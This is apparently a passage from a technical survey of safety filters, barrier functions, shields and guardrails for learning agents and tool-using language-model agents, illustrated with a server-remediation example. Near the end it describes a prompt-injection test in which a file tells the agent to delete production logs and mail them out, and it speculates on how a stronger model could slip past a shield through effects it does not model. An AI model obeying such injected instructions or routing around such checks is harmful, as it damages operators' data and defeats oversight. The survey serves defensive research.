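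A single fallback can confine the system to a small region. Ong, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSpace*, combine several. If each region is controlled invariant, so is their union, because from any state in the union at least one fallback still works. Ordinary filters enforce every barrier at once and would therefore keep the system where all the regions overlap. For simple regions with margins h₁, h₂ and so on, and h for the largest of them, *SafeSpace* instead requires

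dhⱼ/dt ≥ −α(hⱼ) − ωρ(hⱼ − h)

The function ρ is zero when hⱼ equals h and positive otherwise, and the filter chooses ω ≥ 0. For the region with the largest margin, the extra term is zero and the full barrier condition applies. For a region that the system has left, a large enough ω removes the restriction. Where regions overlap, one action must still satisfy all their conditions. The method builds on *optimal-decay* barriers, in which the filter chooses the decay rate along with the action. *SafeSpace* extends the method to regions defined by simulated fallbacks.

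Ong and colleagues tested it in two spacecraft simulations. In the first, a satellite had to keep its heat shield within 80 degrees of a fixed direction while following a path that repeatedly left this range. With five fallbacks, it stayed within the range and followed the path up to the edge, which it could not do with one. In the second, a satellite with very weak thrusters orbited the asteroid Bennu, between a debris field and an outer limit of 1,225 metres. All four filters tested kept it within these limits. The satellite followed the desired orbit most closely with the filter that combined four fallbacks with simulation, and could not get near that orbit with an ordinary barrier.

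The simulated fallback paths need checking at every moment, but *SafeSpace* checks them only at sample times and assumes they are safe in between. It cites other work that adds a margin to cover the gaps. The requirement for a common action could also be hard to meet in a company network. One fallback might isolate infected servers while another moves customers to a standby site that depends on them.

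### When stopping is not a fallback

The simplest fallback is to do nothing. Kim calls a system *passively safe* if it stays in the safe set when the controller takes no action, and points out that many demonstrations of safe robots use such systems. A fleet's capacity is passively safe as long as no machines crash, but its infection margin is not, because an intruder already inside keeps working after the agent stops.

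*From Refusal to Recovery* replaces stopping with a learned recovery. It starts from a failure margin ℓ, such as the distance from a car to the nearest obstacle, and defines the value of a state as

V = the largest, over all policies, of the smallest ℓ that ever occurs

If V is negative, no policy can avoid failure. For the fleet, ℓ is the smaller of the capacity and infection margins, and V is negative at 84 servers with nine infected. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest set within which any filter could keep the system.

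The guardrail, called ReGuard, learns a related quantity Q, the smallest margin that follows if the agent takes a given action and then recovers as well as possible. If Q is positive, ReGuard allows the action. Otherwise, it uses Q to choose a recovery action to substitute. ReGuard is built on a one-billion-parameter language model and trained by reinforcement learning, using the outcomes of whole simulated episodes instead of labels for single actions.

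In a driving simulation described only in text, ReGuard's recovery policy reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A reference policy with full access to the simulation reached it safely in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reached the goal in 39.5% of runs and GPT-4o in 31.7%, although neither was trained on the task. A recovery policy trained on another model's judgement of each action reached it in 44.4%.

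In a shopping simulation, the agent could remove at most five items to bring a cart below $50. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. In a third test, ReGuard gave a simulated driver written advice when the driver's intended action looked unsafe. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and from 26.4% to 41.6% with a driver who listened only to urgent advice.

These results do not guarantee safety. ReGuard detected only 56% of the actions after which its own fallback would fail, so it often overestimated its ability to recover. Blocking unsafe actions gave the lowest failure rate in the driving tests, but only because a refusal ended the simulation before the car could crash. ReGuard also needs a simulator that reports harm reliably. For a remediation agent, that simulator would have to include the intruder's response.

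### Rolling back and asking a person

Undoing a repair can restore a service, but the undo may be incomplete. Removing a faulty patch reopens the flaw, and restarting a machine again does not restore the sessions lost in the first restart. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, present GuardedAct, a system that estimates how safely it could reverse a repair before making it. A language model proposes repairs from a fixed list of five types. GuardedAct simulates each in a digital twin and calculates a *blast radius* B, the sum over nearby services of each one's share of traffic multiplied by the fraction of the simulation it spends degraded. It then computes

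rollback confidence = 1 − (B/B_max)(1 − r)

where B_max is the largest blast radius among the candidates for that incident, and r scores how easily operators can undo that type of action. GuardedAct executes a repair if the confidence is at least 0.6 and otherwise sends it to a person.

| Repair | Reversibility r | Largest B/B_max that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a service | 0.10 | 44% |
| Drain a service of its work | 0.20 | 50% |
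| Shift traffic elsewhere | 0.30 | 57% |
| Limit the rate of requests | 0.45 | 73% |
| Roll back a configuration | 0.90 | 100% |

The formula is a scoring rule and provides no barrier guarantee. A configuration rollback always passes, even if the simulation predicts that it will disable every service. Because B_max depends on the other candidates, a harmful repair can also pass if the model also proposes something much worse. No term accounts for the capacity used by earlier repairs, so a series of acceptable actions could still take the system below its limit.

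Cai and colleagues injected five kinds of fault into a test application running in 30 containers, with 100 trials of each.

| Method | Recovered within five minutes | Healthy services damaged | Successful rollbacks | Average recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 55% | 59.6 s |
| Fixed rules | 66.0% | 19.8% | 62% | 60.0 s |
| Model limited to the five repairs | 78.0% | 14.2% | 70% | 52.6 s |
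| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 90% | 61.4 s |

The reduction in damage is large, and about half of it comes from limiting the model to five types of repair. Even with GuardedAct, one rollback in ten failed. The evidence for the confidence threshold is harder to interpret. Removing the check lowered recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points, yet loosening the threshold to 0.3, which sent only 5% of actions to a person, raised recovery to 94%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The faults were ordinary, such as a memory leak and a wrong setting, with no attacker to exploit the delay.

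GuardedAct sent 35% of its actions to a person, but on average it took only 8.8 seconds longer to recover than the model limited to five repairs. The simulation accounts for 8.2 of those seconds, which leaves almost no time for anyone to read a request. The recovery times therefore appear to exclude realistic human review.

An infection can keep spreading while the filter waits for approval. If six servers are infected and the number doubles every hour, more than ten will be infected after 44 minutes. A filter that asks for approval should therefore set a deadline, which it can calculate from its fallback. With 88 servers and four infected, the person has an hour to answer, minus the time the isolation commands take to work. If no answer arrives by then, the filter has to isolate the infected servers itself, while 80 healthy ones remain.

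## Learning behind a barrier, and learning the barrier itself

Trial and error on a live network can cause outages, so Hammar trained agents in a simulation. Alternatively, a safety filter can stop actions that would break a limit while the agent explores. But the filter changes what the agent learns, because the agent sees the results of the corrected actions rather than those of the actions it proposed.

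### What the agent records

Designers can train an agent without a filter and add one only when the agent is deployed. They can also keep the filter on during training, so that the agent learns how the system behaves with it.

With the filter on, each step has a proposed action and an executed one. A learning algorithm normally stores each step as a state, an action, the next state and a reward, so the designer must choose which action to store. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains that the choice depends on the algorithm. *On-policy* algorithms learn only from the current policy's own choices, so they must store the proposed action with the results of the executed one. *Off-policy* algorithms can learn from any policy's choices, so they may store the executed action instead.

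Suppose all 100 servers in the fleet are in service, the agent proposes isolating nine, and the filter allows only five. An on-policy algorithm records that isolating nine left 95 in service. A proposal to isolate 50 would also have left 95, so the agent has no reason to prefer the smaller number. It may learn a policy that works well behind the filter but would isolate half the fleet without it.

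A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes:

w‖u_proposed − u_executed‖²

At a weight w of 0.1, the penalty for proposing to isolate nine servers is 0.1 × 4² = 1.6, while the penalty for proposing to isolate 50 is 0.1 × 45² = 202.5. This gives the agent an incentive to stay within the limit by itself, at least in the situations it encounters during training.

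### The first experiments

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) say in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* that they were the first to combine control barrier functions with learning algorithms that have no model of the system. They were concerned that an agent might keep refining a proposal that the filter always blocks. If a car's agent proposes an action that would hit an obstacle and the filter steers around it, the next policy should start from the corrected action.

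The method therefore trains a second neural network to approximate the sum of the filter's past corrections, and adds its output to the agent's next proposal. The filter checks the total before the agent acts, so errors in the second network can slow the learning but cannot break the limit.

Cheng and colleagues tested two standard learning algorithms, with and without the filter, on two simulated tasks. In the first, the agent had to keep a pendulum within one radian (57 degrees) of upright. The filter's initial model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%, and the filter learned corrections to the model as training progressed. With the filter, the pendulum never left the safe range during training, while both unfiltered algorithms let it swing far outside. Under the first policy, the pendulum leaned at the edge of the range and the filter held it there. By the end of training,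 the filter no longer needed to correct the policy's actions.

In the second task, the agent drove the fourth of five cars in a line, and the filter enforced a gap of two metres. Almost every unfiltered trial included a collision, even late in training, but no filtered trial did. One of the two algorithms never learned to drive well, but it still kept its distance when filtered. The filter could therefore keep the agent safe without successful learning, provided it had a suitable safe set, which Cheng and colleagues assumed the designer could supply.

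### What happens when the filter comes off

Later experiments measured how much an agent comes to rely on its filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to follow a figure-eight that extended slightly beyond its permitted area. Their filter searched for a safe sequence of actions over the next 20 steps instead of using a barrier function, but it corrected proposals in the same way.

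Without the filter, the drone broke a limit in 82.8% of training steps. With the filter, the correction penalty and safe starting positions together, it did so in 0.22%. Each training step took about 12 milliseconds instead of two, but the drone needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a good score.

The effect of removing the filter depended on the penalty weight. At a weight of 1, the drone's average score fell from 214 to 31 out of a possible 250, while at a weight of 10 it stayed at 211. Even at the higher weight, the unfiltered drone broke its limits, so a good score without the filter did not mean the drone was safe.

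*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of the filter and the penalty. The agent had to reach a goal among obstacles without hitting anything, in 1,000 random layouts. The filter enforced a barrier condition, and the penalty applied to violations of that condition and to the size of the filter's correction.

| Used in training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
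|---|---|---|
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When tested without the filter, the agent that had trained with a filter but no penalty did worse than one that had never had a filter. The penalty accounted for almost all of the improvement over the agent trained with neither, and adding the filter to the penalty during training raised success by less than one more percentage point. The filter helped by preventing collisions during training and speeding up learning.

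Yang and colleagues argue that an agent can learn the safety limits well enough to work without a filter, which helps when noisy sensors make a filter unreliable. A humanoid robot they trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs 30 centimetres high. For a remediation agent, a failure rate of 7% without the filter would be a strong reason to leave the filter on.

### Training through the filter

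If the filter's correction is a smooth calculation, it can also serve as the last layer of the agent's neural network. The training algorithm works out how a small change in the proposal would change the executed action, and uses this to adjust the network. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) used this design in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* for a simulated drone that had to follow a vertical loop while staying below a three-metre ceiling. The top of the loop was half a metre above the ceiling, so the drone had to leave the loop to stay safe.

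The drone trained and flown with the layer stayed below the ceiling in all 10,000 test flights. When Yun and colleagues removed the layer after training, no flight was safe. When they added the layer only after training, every flight was safe, but the drone followed its path 41–45% less accurately. Safety therefore came entirely from using the layer in flight, and training through it improved accuracy. Training took about 13 hours on one graphics processor.

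A zero training signal plausibly explains the complete failure without the layer. If a filter turns every proposal above five isolations per hour into exactly five, a small change to a proposal of nine does not affect the outcome. The training signal is then zero, so training does not move the proposal back towards five. A layer of this kind also requires actions that can vary smoothly, so it cannot be used for the choice of whether to isolate a server.

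*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit from training with the filter on a standard test where a simulated car drives in circles. An agent trained with the filter scored 19.2 on average, compared with 9.0 for one that was given the filter only after training.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a safety filter need not limit how good an agent can become, as engineers had long suspected it must. Zhang and colleagues give two conditions. The filter must keep the system in states from which it can remain safe, and it must leave unchanged any action that already does so. The best policy behind such a filter then achieves as much reward as the best safe policy.

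Barrier filters often fail the second condition. At γ = 0.25, the fleet's filter rejects every isolation once 83 servers are left, although the company's limit is 80. An agent that trains behind this filter can never learn when the last three isolations the limit allows would be worth using.

### Limits on averages and limits on every step

Constrained reinforcement learning puts the limit in the training objective instead of a filter. The agent maximizes its expected reward while keeping its expected total cost below a chosen limit d. *Lagrangian* methods do this by subtracting λ times the cost from the reward. They raise λ when the average cost is above d and lower it when it is below. The agent usually has to break the limit many times before λ reaches a suitable value.

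Suppose a company measures each incident by the fleet's largest shortfall below 80 servers in service, and accepts an average shortfall of up to one server per incident. An agent keeps at least 80 servers in service in 95 of 100 incidents. In the other five, it isolates 40 at once and leaves 60, a shortfall of 20. The average is 5 × 20 / 100 = 1, so the agent meets the constraint despite five serious outages. A barrier filter would have reduced the number of servers isolated in each of those five incidents.

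Setting d to zero would rule out the outages in theory, but the algorithm estimates the average from a sample of incidents. If an outage occurs once in 1,000 incidents, a sample of 100 contains none about 90% of the time.

Yun and colleagues compared several approaches on the drone loop, training each ten times and testing it on 10,000 flights.

| Method | Flights without a violation | Typical position error |
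|---|---|---|
| Small penalty for violations | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Large penalty for violations | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian method | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Constrained policy optimization, which limits expected cost at each update | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| High-order barrier filter | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Filter layer with a learned fallback | 100% | 0.59 m |

The comparison favors the filters because they had the drone's exact equations of motion, while the penalty and constrained methods had to learn by trial and error. The main advantage of constrained learning for computer networks is that it doesn't need such equations, which rarely exist for networks. A limit on the average also suits quantities that matter only as a total, such as the staff hours an agent uses in a month.

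Scoring an agent on an average can even reward harmful behaviour. *Safe Load Balancing in Software-Defined-Networking* (Dinh, Quang and Leguay, 2024) describes agents that divide a company's traffic among several network paths to minimize the average delay. Such an agent can improve its score by overloading a link until the link drops traffic, because dropped traffic isn't counted in the average.

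Dinh and colleagues added a barrier function to an agent that routes network traffic, limiting the load on each link. When the agent proposes an unsafe traffic split, the filter searches for a nearby split that respects the limits. In two simulators, one of which models individual data packets, the filter kept traffic within link capacity during both training and testing, and delays were close to the lowest achievable. The agent does not make repairs, but its setting is much closer to a company network than a drone or a car is.

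### A defence agent that checks logical rules

A filter can also test actions against logical rules instead of a margin. *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021) describes an agent that defends a simulated industrial network this way. The agent adjusts how many detectors are active and how suspicious a device must look before the agent wipes and reinstalls it. Its checks use a *satisfiability solver*, a program that determines whether any values can meet a set of logical and numerical conditions.

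1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The solver checks whether the agent can carry it out within the expected energy budget and with enough detectors on every device.
3. If not, the agent receives a penalty and proposes something else, and nothing happens on the network.
4. If the action passes, the agent executes it and observes the result.
5. A second check tests whether the actual energy use and the losses from reinstalling healthy devices were tolerable. If not, the agent receives another penalty.

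Dutta and colleagues simulated networks of 100 and 200 devices and three types of attacker, which differed in stealth and in how widely they spread. The attacker won by taking control of half the devices, which happened in well under 1% of test runs. The check before execution raised the agent's average reward by 17–70%, depending on the attacker and the network.

The paper says the design guarantees that the agent satisfies all requirements, but the second check comes too late to guarantee this. Losses from reinstalling healthy devices are the self-inflicted harm a remediation agent most needs to avoid, but this agent learns of them only after it acts. The agent can also add its own rules, such as never cutting a certain connection, but only after seeing the damage several times. A barrier on spare capacity would test the predicted loss before the action. The first check also covers only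 the present action, so an action that passes can lead to a state in which every further action breaks a rule.

### Training a barrier from examples

The filters so far needed a person to write down h. When nobody can find a formula for h, a neural network can learn the function from examples, and the result is called a *neural* control barrier function. The survey *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists early versions that learned from expert demonstrations and others for teams of agents.

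A typical training procedure starts with states that carry the label safe or unsafe. It then adjusts the network to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly h violates three requirements. With ε as a small positive number, the loss is the sum of these averages:

- over safe states, max(0, ε − h(x))
- over unsafe states, max(0, ε + h(x))
- over safe states, max(0, (1 − γ)h(x) + ε − the largest h(next) that any action can achieve)

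The first average is zero when h is at least ε in every safe example, and the second is zero when h is at most −ε in every unsafe one. The third is zero when every safe example has some action that satisfies the barrier condition by a margin of at least ε. Calculating the third average requires a model that predicts the next state.

Training states need careful labeling, because a state within the limits may already lead to a violation whatever the agent does, as in the earlier example of a fleet with exactly 80 servers in service and ten infected. If the training data label this state safe and its successors unsafe, no function can bring the loss to zero.

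Even a loss of zero would not prove that the neural network is right about states outside the examples. Suppose the company's login service runs on two of the 100 servers, and everyone is locked out if both are lost. There are 4,950 possible pairs of servers. If the training data contain 1,000 pairs chosen at random, they miss the critical one about 80% of the time. The network may then rate that pair as safe because all the similar examples were safe. Training several neural networks and comparing their answers can reveal where the data are thin. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this approach for routing traffic in company networks. But all the neural networks could still give the same wrong answer for the missing pair.

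Zhang and colleagues avoid labels and models by learning from trial and error. Like ReGuard, their network estimates the worst harm that will follow an action if a learned recovery policy then takes over. A second network learns to correct proposed actions whose estimated harm is too high, changing them as little as possible. If every action looks unsafe, it shifts the proposed action towards the one with the least predicted harm.

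They tested this filter on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to stay out of zones representing people.

| Task and controller | Runs without entering a zone | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, no filter | 80.4% | 2,428 |
| Walking, best-scoring barrier filter with equal safety | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Walking, learned filter | 99.95% | 2,365 |
| After a push, no filter | 21.5% | 123 |
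| After a push, safest barrier filter | 84.5% | 116 |
| After a push, learned filter | 85.5% | 80 |

The barrier filters modeled the robot simply as a moving point. When the robot was walking, the learned filter was as safe as the barrier filters and scored higher. After a push, it was slightly safer but scored much lower, because the robot fell away from the zone instead of keeping its balance. Zhang and colleagues describe the learned values as practical estimates, not a formal certificate. Even with a safety rate of 99.95%, the walking robot entered a zone in two of 4,096 runs.

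### Proving that a trained barrier works

*Formal verification* tries to prove that the barrier condition holds in every state of a region. In one method, a satisfiability solver uses the equations of the network and the system to search for a counterexample, a state where h is positive but no action meets the condition. If the solver finds one, the designer adds it to the training data and retrains the network. If the solver proves that none exists, h is valid for the modelled dynamics.

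The difficulty grows quickly with the size of the network. Many networks consist of units that either pass on their input or output zero, and 30 such units have about a billion on-off combinations. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case the work still doubles with every added unit.

Another method checks the condition on a grid of states and uses a limit on how steeply it can change. If the condition changes by at most K per unit of distance and every state lies within distance r of a grid point, then satisfying it with a margin of Kr at each grid point guarantees that it holds at every state. This works for a few variables but not for many, because the grid grows too large. With 200 grid points per variable, three variables require eight million points and ten require about 10²³.

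Yun and colleagues likewise cite poor scaling with the number of state variables as the main weakness of verified barriers. A designer can reduce the problem by verifying a barrier for a simpler model. Elnaggar's 2024 dissertation, *Towards Safer Autonomous Systems*, for example, verifies a barrier for a model of a vehicle's motion and uses that barrier to build a neural network that filters a learned controller's actions.

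Some descriptions of a company's fleet are small enough to check completely. If the state consists only of the number of servers in service and how many of those are infected, a fleet of 100 has 5,151 possible states, and a program can test them all in moments. However, these counts cannot show whether both login servers are down. Recording each server separately as in or out of service, and as infected or clean, gives 4¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁶⁰.

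Yun and colleagues used a learned component without verifying it. Their filter for a drone uses a backup control barrier function, and its fallback is a neural network trained to return the drone quickly to a small backup set around steady flight. They proved safety only for that set, where a simple controller can hold the drone. A poorly trained network would shrink the range of states the filter permits, but the filter would never rely on a recovery that failed in simulation.

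The learned recovery succeeded from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for a hand-designed one. In the same way, a language model could write containment plans for a remediation agent, and a filter would accept a plan as a fallback only if it worked in simulation. The guarantee would then depend on the simulator's accuracy, and Yun and colleagues assumed that their simulator was exact.

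### Learning safe settings on a mobile network

*Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) studies a system much closer to IT operations. In a cloud radio access network, software on shared servers does much of the work of mobile base stations, and operators can change how much computing power each part receives. While the network is running, the paper's method learns which settings are safe.

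Its *safe region* differs from a barrier's safe set. It contains settings instead of states, and it allows some failures. A setting u belongs to the region if

P(the network meets its requirements | the operator sets u) ≥ δ

where δ is the required safety level. The method first watches the network without changing anything. Simple correlations could mislead it at this stage. If operators add processors when traffic is heavy, for example, the data may link more processors to slower service. The method therefore uses a diagram of which variables influence which others, with 220 variables and 367 links, to separate causes from coincidences.

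The method then experiments, using a statistical model called a Gaussian process to estimate each setting's probability of success and the uncertainty of that estimate. It counts a setting as safe only if the estimate minus an allowance for uncertainty is at least δ. Among the safe settings, it tries the one with the greatest uncertainty per unit of cost, observes the network and updates the model. The estimated safe region grows as uncertainty falls.

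Hammar and colleagues prove that, with at least a chosen probability, every setting in the estimated region is safe. The proof assumes independent samples, a sufficiently smooth relationship between settings and success, and a network whose behaviour does not change.

In a simulation of servers that had to respond within 50 milliseconds, the method made about six unsafe trials before it settled, while two constrained reinforcement learning algorithms made more than 60,000 each. The gap overstates the method's advantage, because those algorithms were searching for one good policy, not mapping the safe region. Even so, 60,000 unsafe trials are too many for a live network, and at 15 seconds per trial they would take 250 hours.

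The researchers then ran the method on a 5G testbed with four base stations and simulated radio links, after collecting 168 hours of monitoring data. In one task, the method had to learn when a busy base station should hand over users to its neighbour. The monitoring data already covered the full range of settings, and using them cut the number of unsafe trials about tenfold. In the other task, the method had to find processor allocations that kept data flowing fast enough without using too much power. The data covered only allocations between 0.6 and 1.0 processor cores, out of a permitted range of 0.3 to 3, so they helped little and the method needed several unsafe trials. Logs from a company's normal operations would have the same gap, since they contain few mass isolations.

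Hammar and colleagues name incident response as one function that a learned safe region could protect. The testbed settings would be too lenient for that, because they required a success probability of only 80%, with 70% confidence in the estimated region. If an agent took ten independent actions, each with exactly an 80% chance of meeting the requirements, all ten would meet them only about 11% of the time.

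## Filters for agents that act through tool calls

An agent built on a language model acts through *tool calls*, requests such as "delete this volume" or "revoke this key" that other software carries out. A barrier condition fits such an agent poorly. A tool call is usually all or nothing, so a filter can't scale it down to a safe size. The filter also has no derivative to test, because no equation gives the rate at which a deletion changes a safety margin. The harm can also come in a single irreversible step. PocketOS lost its database nine seconds after the agent's call, and there was no gradual decline in a safety margin beforehand for a barrier condition to slow.

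*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) points out that companies replace the language model behind an agent every few months, so any safety analysis of one particular model soon goes out of date.

### From a margin to a list of permitted actions

Forward invariance doesn't itself depend on derivatives. If a system has finitely many states, and an engineer knows where each action can lead, a program can find an invariant set by elimination. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, use the standard method:

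1. Start with every acceptable state.
2. Remove each state in which no action keeps all possible outcomes inside the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass removes nothing.

The remaining states form the largest set in which a filter can keep the system. A *shield* is a filter that lists, for each of these states, the actions that can lead only to states in the set.

In the fleet example, where infections double every hour and no isolated server returns to service, the first pass removes the state with 80 servers in service and ten infected. The second pass removes the state with 84 in service and nine infected, because the only action that meets both limits leads to the state removed in the first pass.

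The remaining states are those that pass the earlier fallback test, in which the agent could isolate every infected server at once and still keep 80 in service. For example, with 88 servers in service and four infected, the shield permits isolating any number of the infected servers, including none.

The shield has no decay rate and allows the company's capacity to fall to 80 servers, so a designer who wants a reserve like the barrier filter's has to set a higher limit.

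*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) traces shields to work by Bloem et al. (2015) and Alshiekh et al. (2018), which Jansen et al. (2020) extended to actions with random outcomes. Ray also proves which rules a filter can enforce if it must decide before an irreversible call. Such a filter can cap the total amount an agent transfers in a day, or block every message after a user revokes access, but it can't ensure that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. The filter can't determine beforehand whether the confirmation will follow, and blocking the payment would also stop agents that would have confirmed it. By the same reasoning, a shield can stop a remediation agent from having more than 20 servers out of service, but it can't ensure that each one eventually returns to service.

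Some rules depend on facts that only a fallible judge can supply, such as whether a server is infected. Ray shows that a filter enforcing such a rule has to trade missed violations against false alarms, and that no extra layer using the same information can avoid this tradeoff. Blocking an action also changes what the agent proposes next, so error rates measured on an unfiltered agent may not hold once the filter is on.

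*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a satisfiability solver to check each action against hand-written security rules before it runs. The filter stopped every attack in simulations of a bank transfer and a data theft, and the core check took 0.44 milliseconds. The proof assumes that every action has one known result, that the rules are right and that nothing bypasses the monitor. Repairs can violate the first assumption because a patch may install cleanly or leave the server unable to start.

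### A bound on harm estimated from logs

Baheri and Wei's shield accounts for uncertain outcomes and uses ordinary logs to estimate their probabilities. The engineer first chooses a few *predicates*, true-or-false facts such as "the agent has write access" or "an irreversible call has run". Their values make up the state s, which stands in for the whole transcript of the agent's work. The actions are a finite list of call types, which can distinguish calls whose details matter, such as deletions inside and outside a protected directory. In every state, the shield permits the action HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a person.

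The method makes four assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Markov property | The present state and action fix the probabilities of the next state, and the rest of the transcript adds nothing |
| Irreversibility | A system that enters an unsafe state stays there |
| Safe stop | From any state that is not already unsafe, HALT leads to a safe end |
| Controller independence | The same call in the same state has the same outcome probabilities, whichever model issues it |

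Suppose for now that the engineer knows P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability of harm within k more calls that any model could cause while obeying the shield. V is always one in an unsafe state and zero after HALT. With no calls left, it is zero in every other state as well. With k calls left, those other states have

Vₖ(s) = the maximum over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ₋₁(s′)

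where the sum runs over all possible next states. For example, if a permitted call causes harm 1% of the time and otherwise changes nothing, V₁ is 1%, V₂ is 1.99% and V₁₀ is about 9.6%.

The bound still holds when the model changes because it uses the maximum risk over all permitted actions. Any model chooses one of these actions or a random mixture of them, and the average risk of a mixture can't exceed the risk of its riskiest action. This is true even if an attacker has taken over the model. A company can therefore change models without recalculating the bound, provided that the tools, permissions, environment, predicates and definition of harm stay the same.

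In practice, the engineer has to estimate P. Each log entry records a state, an action and the next state, so a program can count how often each outcome followed each state–action pair. But the agent chose its actions in response to earlier outcomes, which can bias these counts. If it dropped a tool after the first failure, the tool's record would always end in a failure. Baheri and Wei avoid this bias by fixing a number n₀ before looking at the logs and using exactly the first n₀ observations of each pair.

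They then surround each estimate with a *confidence set* of all the probabilities that the data cannot rule out. The distance between two sets of probabilities is the sum of the absolute differences between them, and the confidence set extends to a distance of

β = √((2/n₀) ln((2ᵐ − 2)R/δ))

Here m is the number of outcomes the engineer lists as possible for the pair, R is the number of pairs with uncertain outcomes, and δ is the accepted chance that at least one confidence set misses the true probabilities. The recursion uses the most harmful probabilities in each set, which it finds by moving up to β/2 of probability from the least risky outcomes to the riskiest. If the logs contain fewer than n₀ observations of a pair, the recursion assigns probability 1 to the worst outcome on the engineer's list. It therefore accounts for hazards that never appear in the logs, as long as the engineer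 listed them.

This cautious recursion produces a bound, V̄. With confidence of at least 1 − δ, no model that obeys the shield has a probability of harm above V̄ during the task. The designer chooses a risk budget ε, and an algorithm forbids actions one at a time until V̄ is at most ε. The algorithm favours removals that cut the most risk for the least loss of useful work, though it may not find the least restrictive shield. In the worst case, the shield permits only HALT, which meets any risk budget but prevents the agent from doing useful work.

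The budget applies to each task. If every task carried the full risk allowed by a 5% budget, harm would be more likely than not within 14 tasks.

Tight bounds also require a lot of data. Suppose there are 96 uncertain pairs with two outcomes each, δ is 5%, and one useful call has never caused harm in 4,000 observations. The confidence set still allows a 3.2% chance of harm per call, or about 28% over ten calls. Reducing the ten-call chance to 5% would take about 158,000 observations. The method is therefore most practical when the agent can do its job without the dangerous calls.

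### Tests in a grid and a file system

Baheri and Wei first checked the bound in a simulated grid of 49 cells where they knew the true probabilities. The agent had to cross from corner to corner around a block of unsafe cells, and its moves sometimes slipped. With 12,000 logged episodes and a 10% budget, the certified risk was at most 7.2%, while the true worst case was 0.9%. They repeated the test with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sample sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified one. However, the shield was so conservative that it forbade half of all state–action pairs. It would have forbidden about a quarter if it could have used the discarded observations.

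The second environment was a simulated file system with five tools (read, change permissions, write, delete and send) plus HALT. The agent had to obtain confirmation and then make an authorised change in a production directory. It could do harm by giving itself access to production before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting a file elsewhere and then sending data out. Baheri and Wei built five shields from logs of 4,000 episodes in which a competent scripted agent never took either route, and averaged the results over 200 repetitions.

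| Shield | Certified risk | Harm caused by an adversarial controller | State–action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, which treats the estimates as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Policy-specific, which covers only the logged agent | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Count threshold, which forbids pairs seen fewer than ten times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

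The plug-in shield certified zero risk because it assigned the unseen hazards a probability of zero, and an adversary then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's shield stopped the adversary by forbidding about four of the 96 pairs, and the competent agent still succeeded in 99% of its tasks. This shield also certified zero risk, which suggests that none of the outcomes listed for the permitted calls could lead to harm. If so, the result depends more on the engineer's list of possible outcomes than on the estimated probabilities.

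Baheri and Wei then tested seven controllers behind the same shield without refitting it. One was the scripted agent, and the other six were Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two randomness settings. After a blocked call, a language model could try again, but the shield halted the task at the fourth blocked call in a row. In 39 of each controller's 150 episodes, the first file the agent read contained a *prompt injection*, a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out.

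The share of harmful episodes ranged from zero to 84.7% without the shield, while none of the 1,050 episodes with the shield was harmful. For a single controller, 150 episodes without harm show with 95% confidence that the true rate of harmful episodes is at most 2%.

With randomness turned off, the 7B model did harm only when attacked, but the attack succeeded in 31 of 39 episodes. The shield prevented all 31 by blocking the injected deletions, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3%. The 3B model succeeded in 38.7% of episodes with the shield and 3.3% without it. It tended to raise its own permissions before getting confirmation, and when the shield blocked this, it went back for the confirmation. The 1.5B model, also with randomness turned off, always began with the forbidden call and never completed the task.

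These are small, old models. A more capable one couldn't break the bound by choosing permitted calls more cleverly, because the recursion already assumes the worst choice. But it might find an effect that the predicates don't describe, such as a way to delete data through the writing tool.

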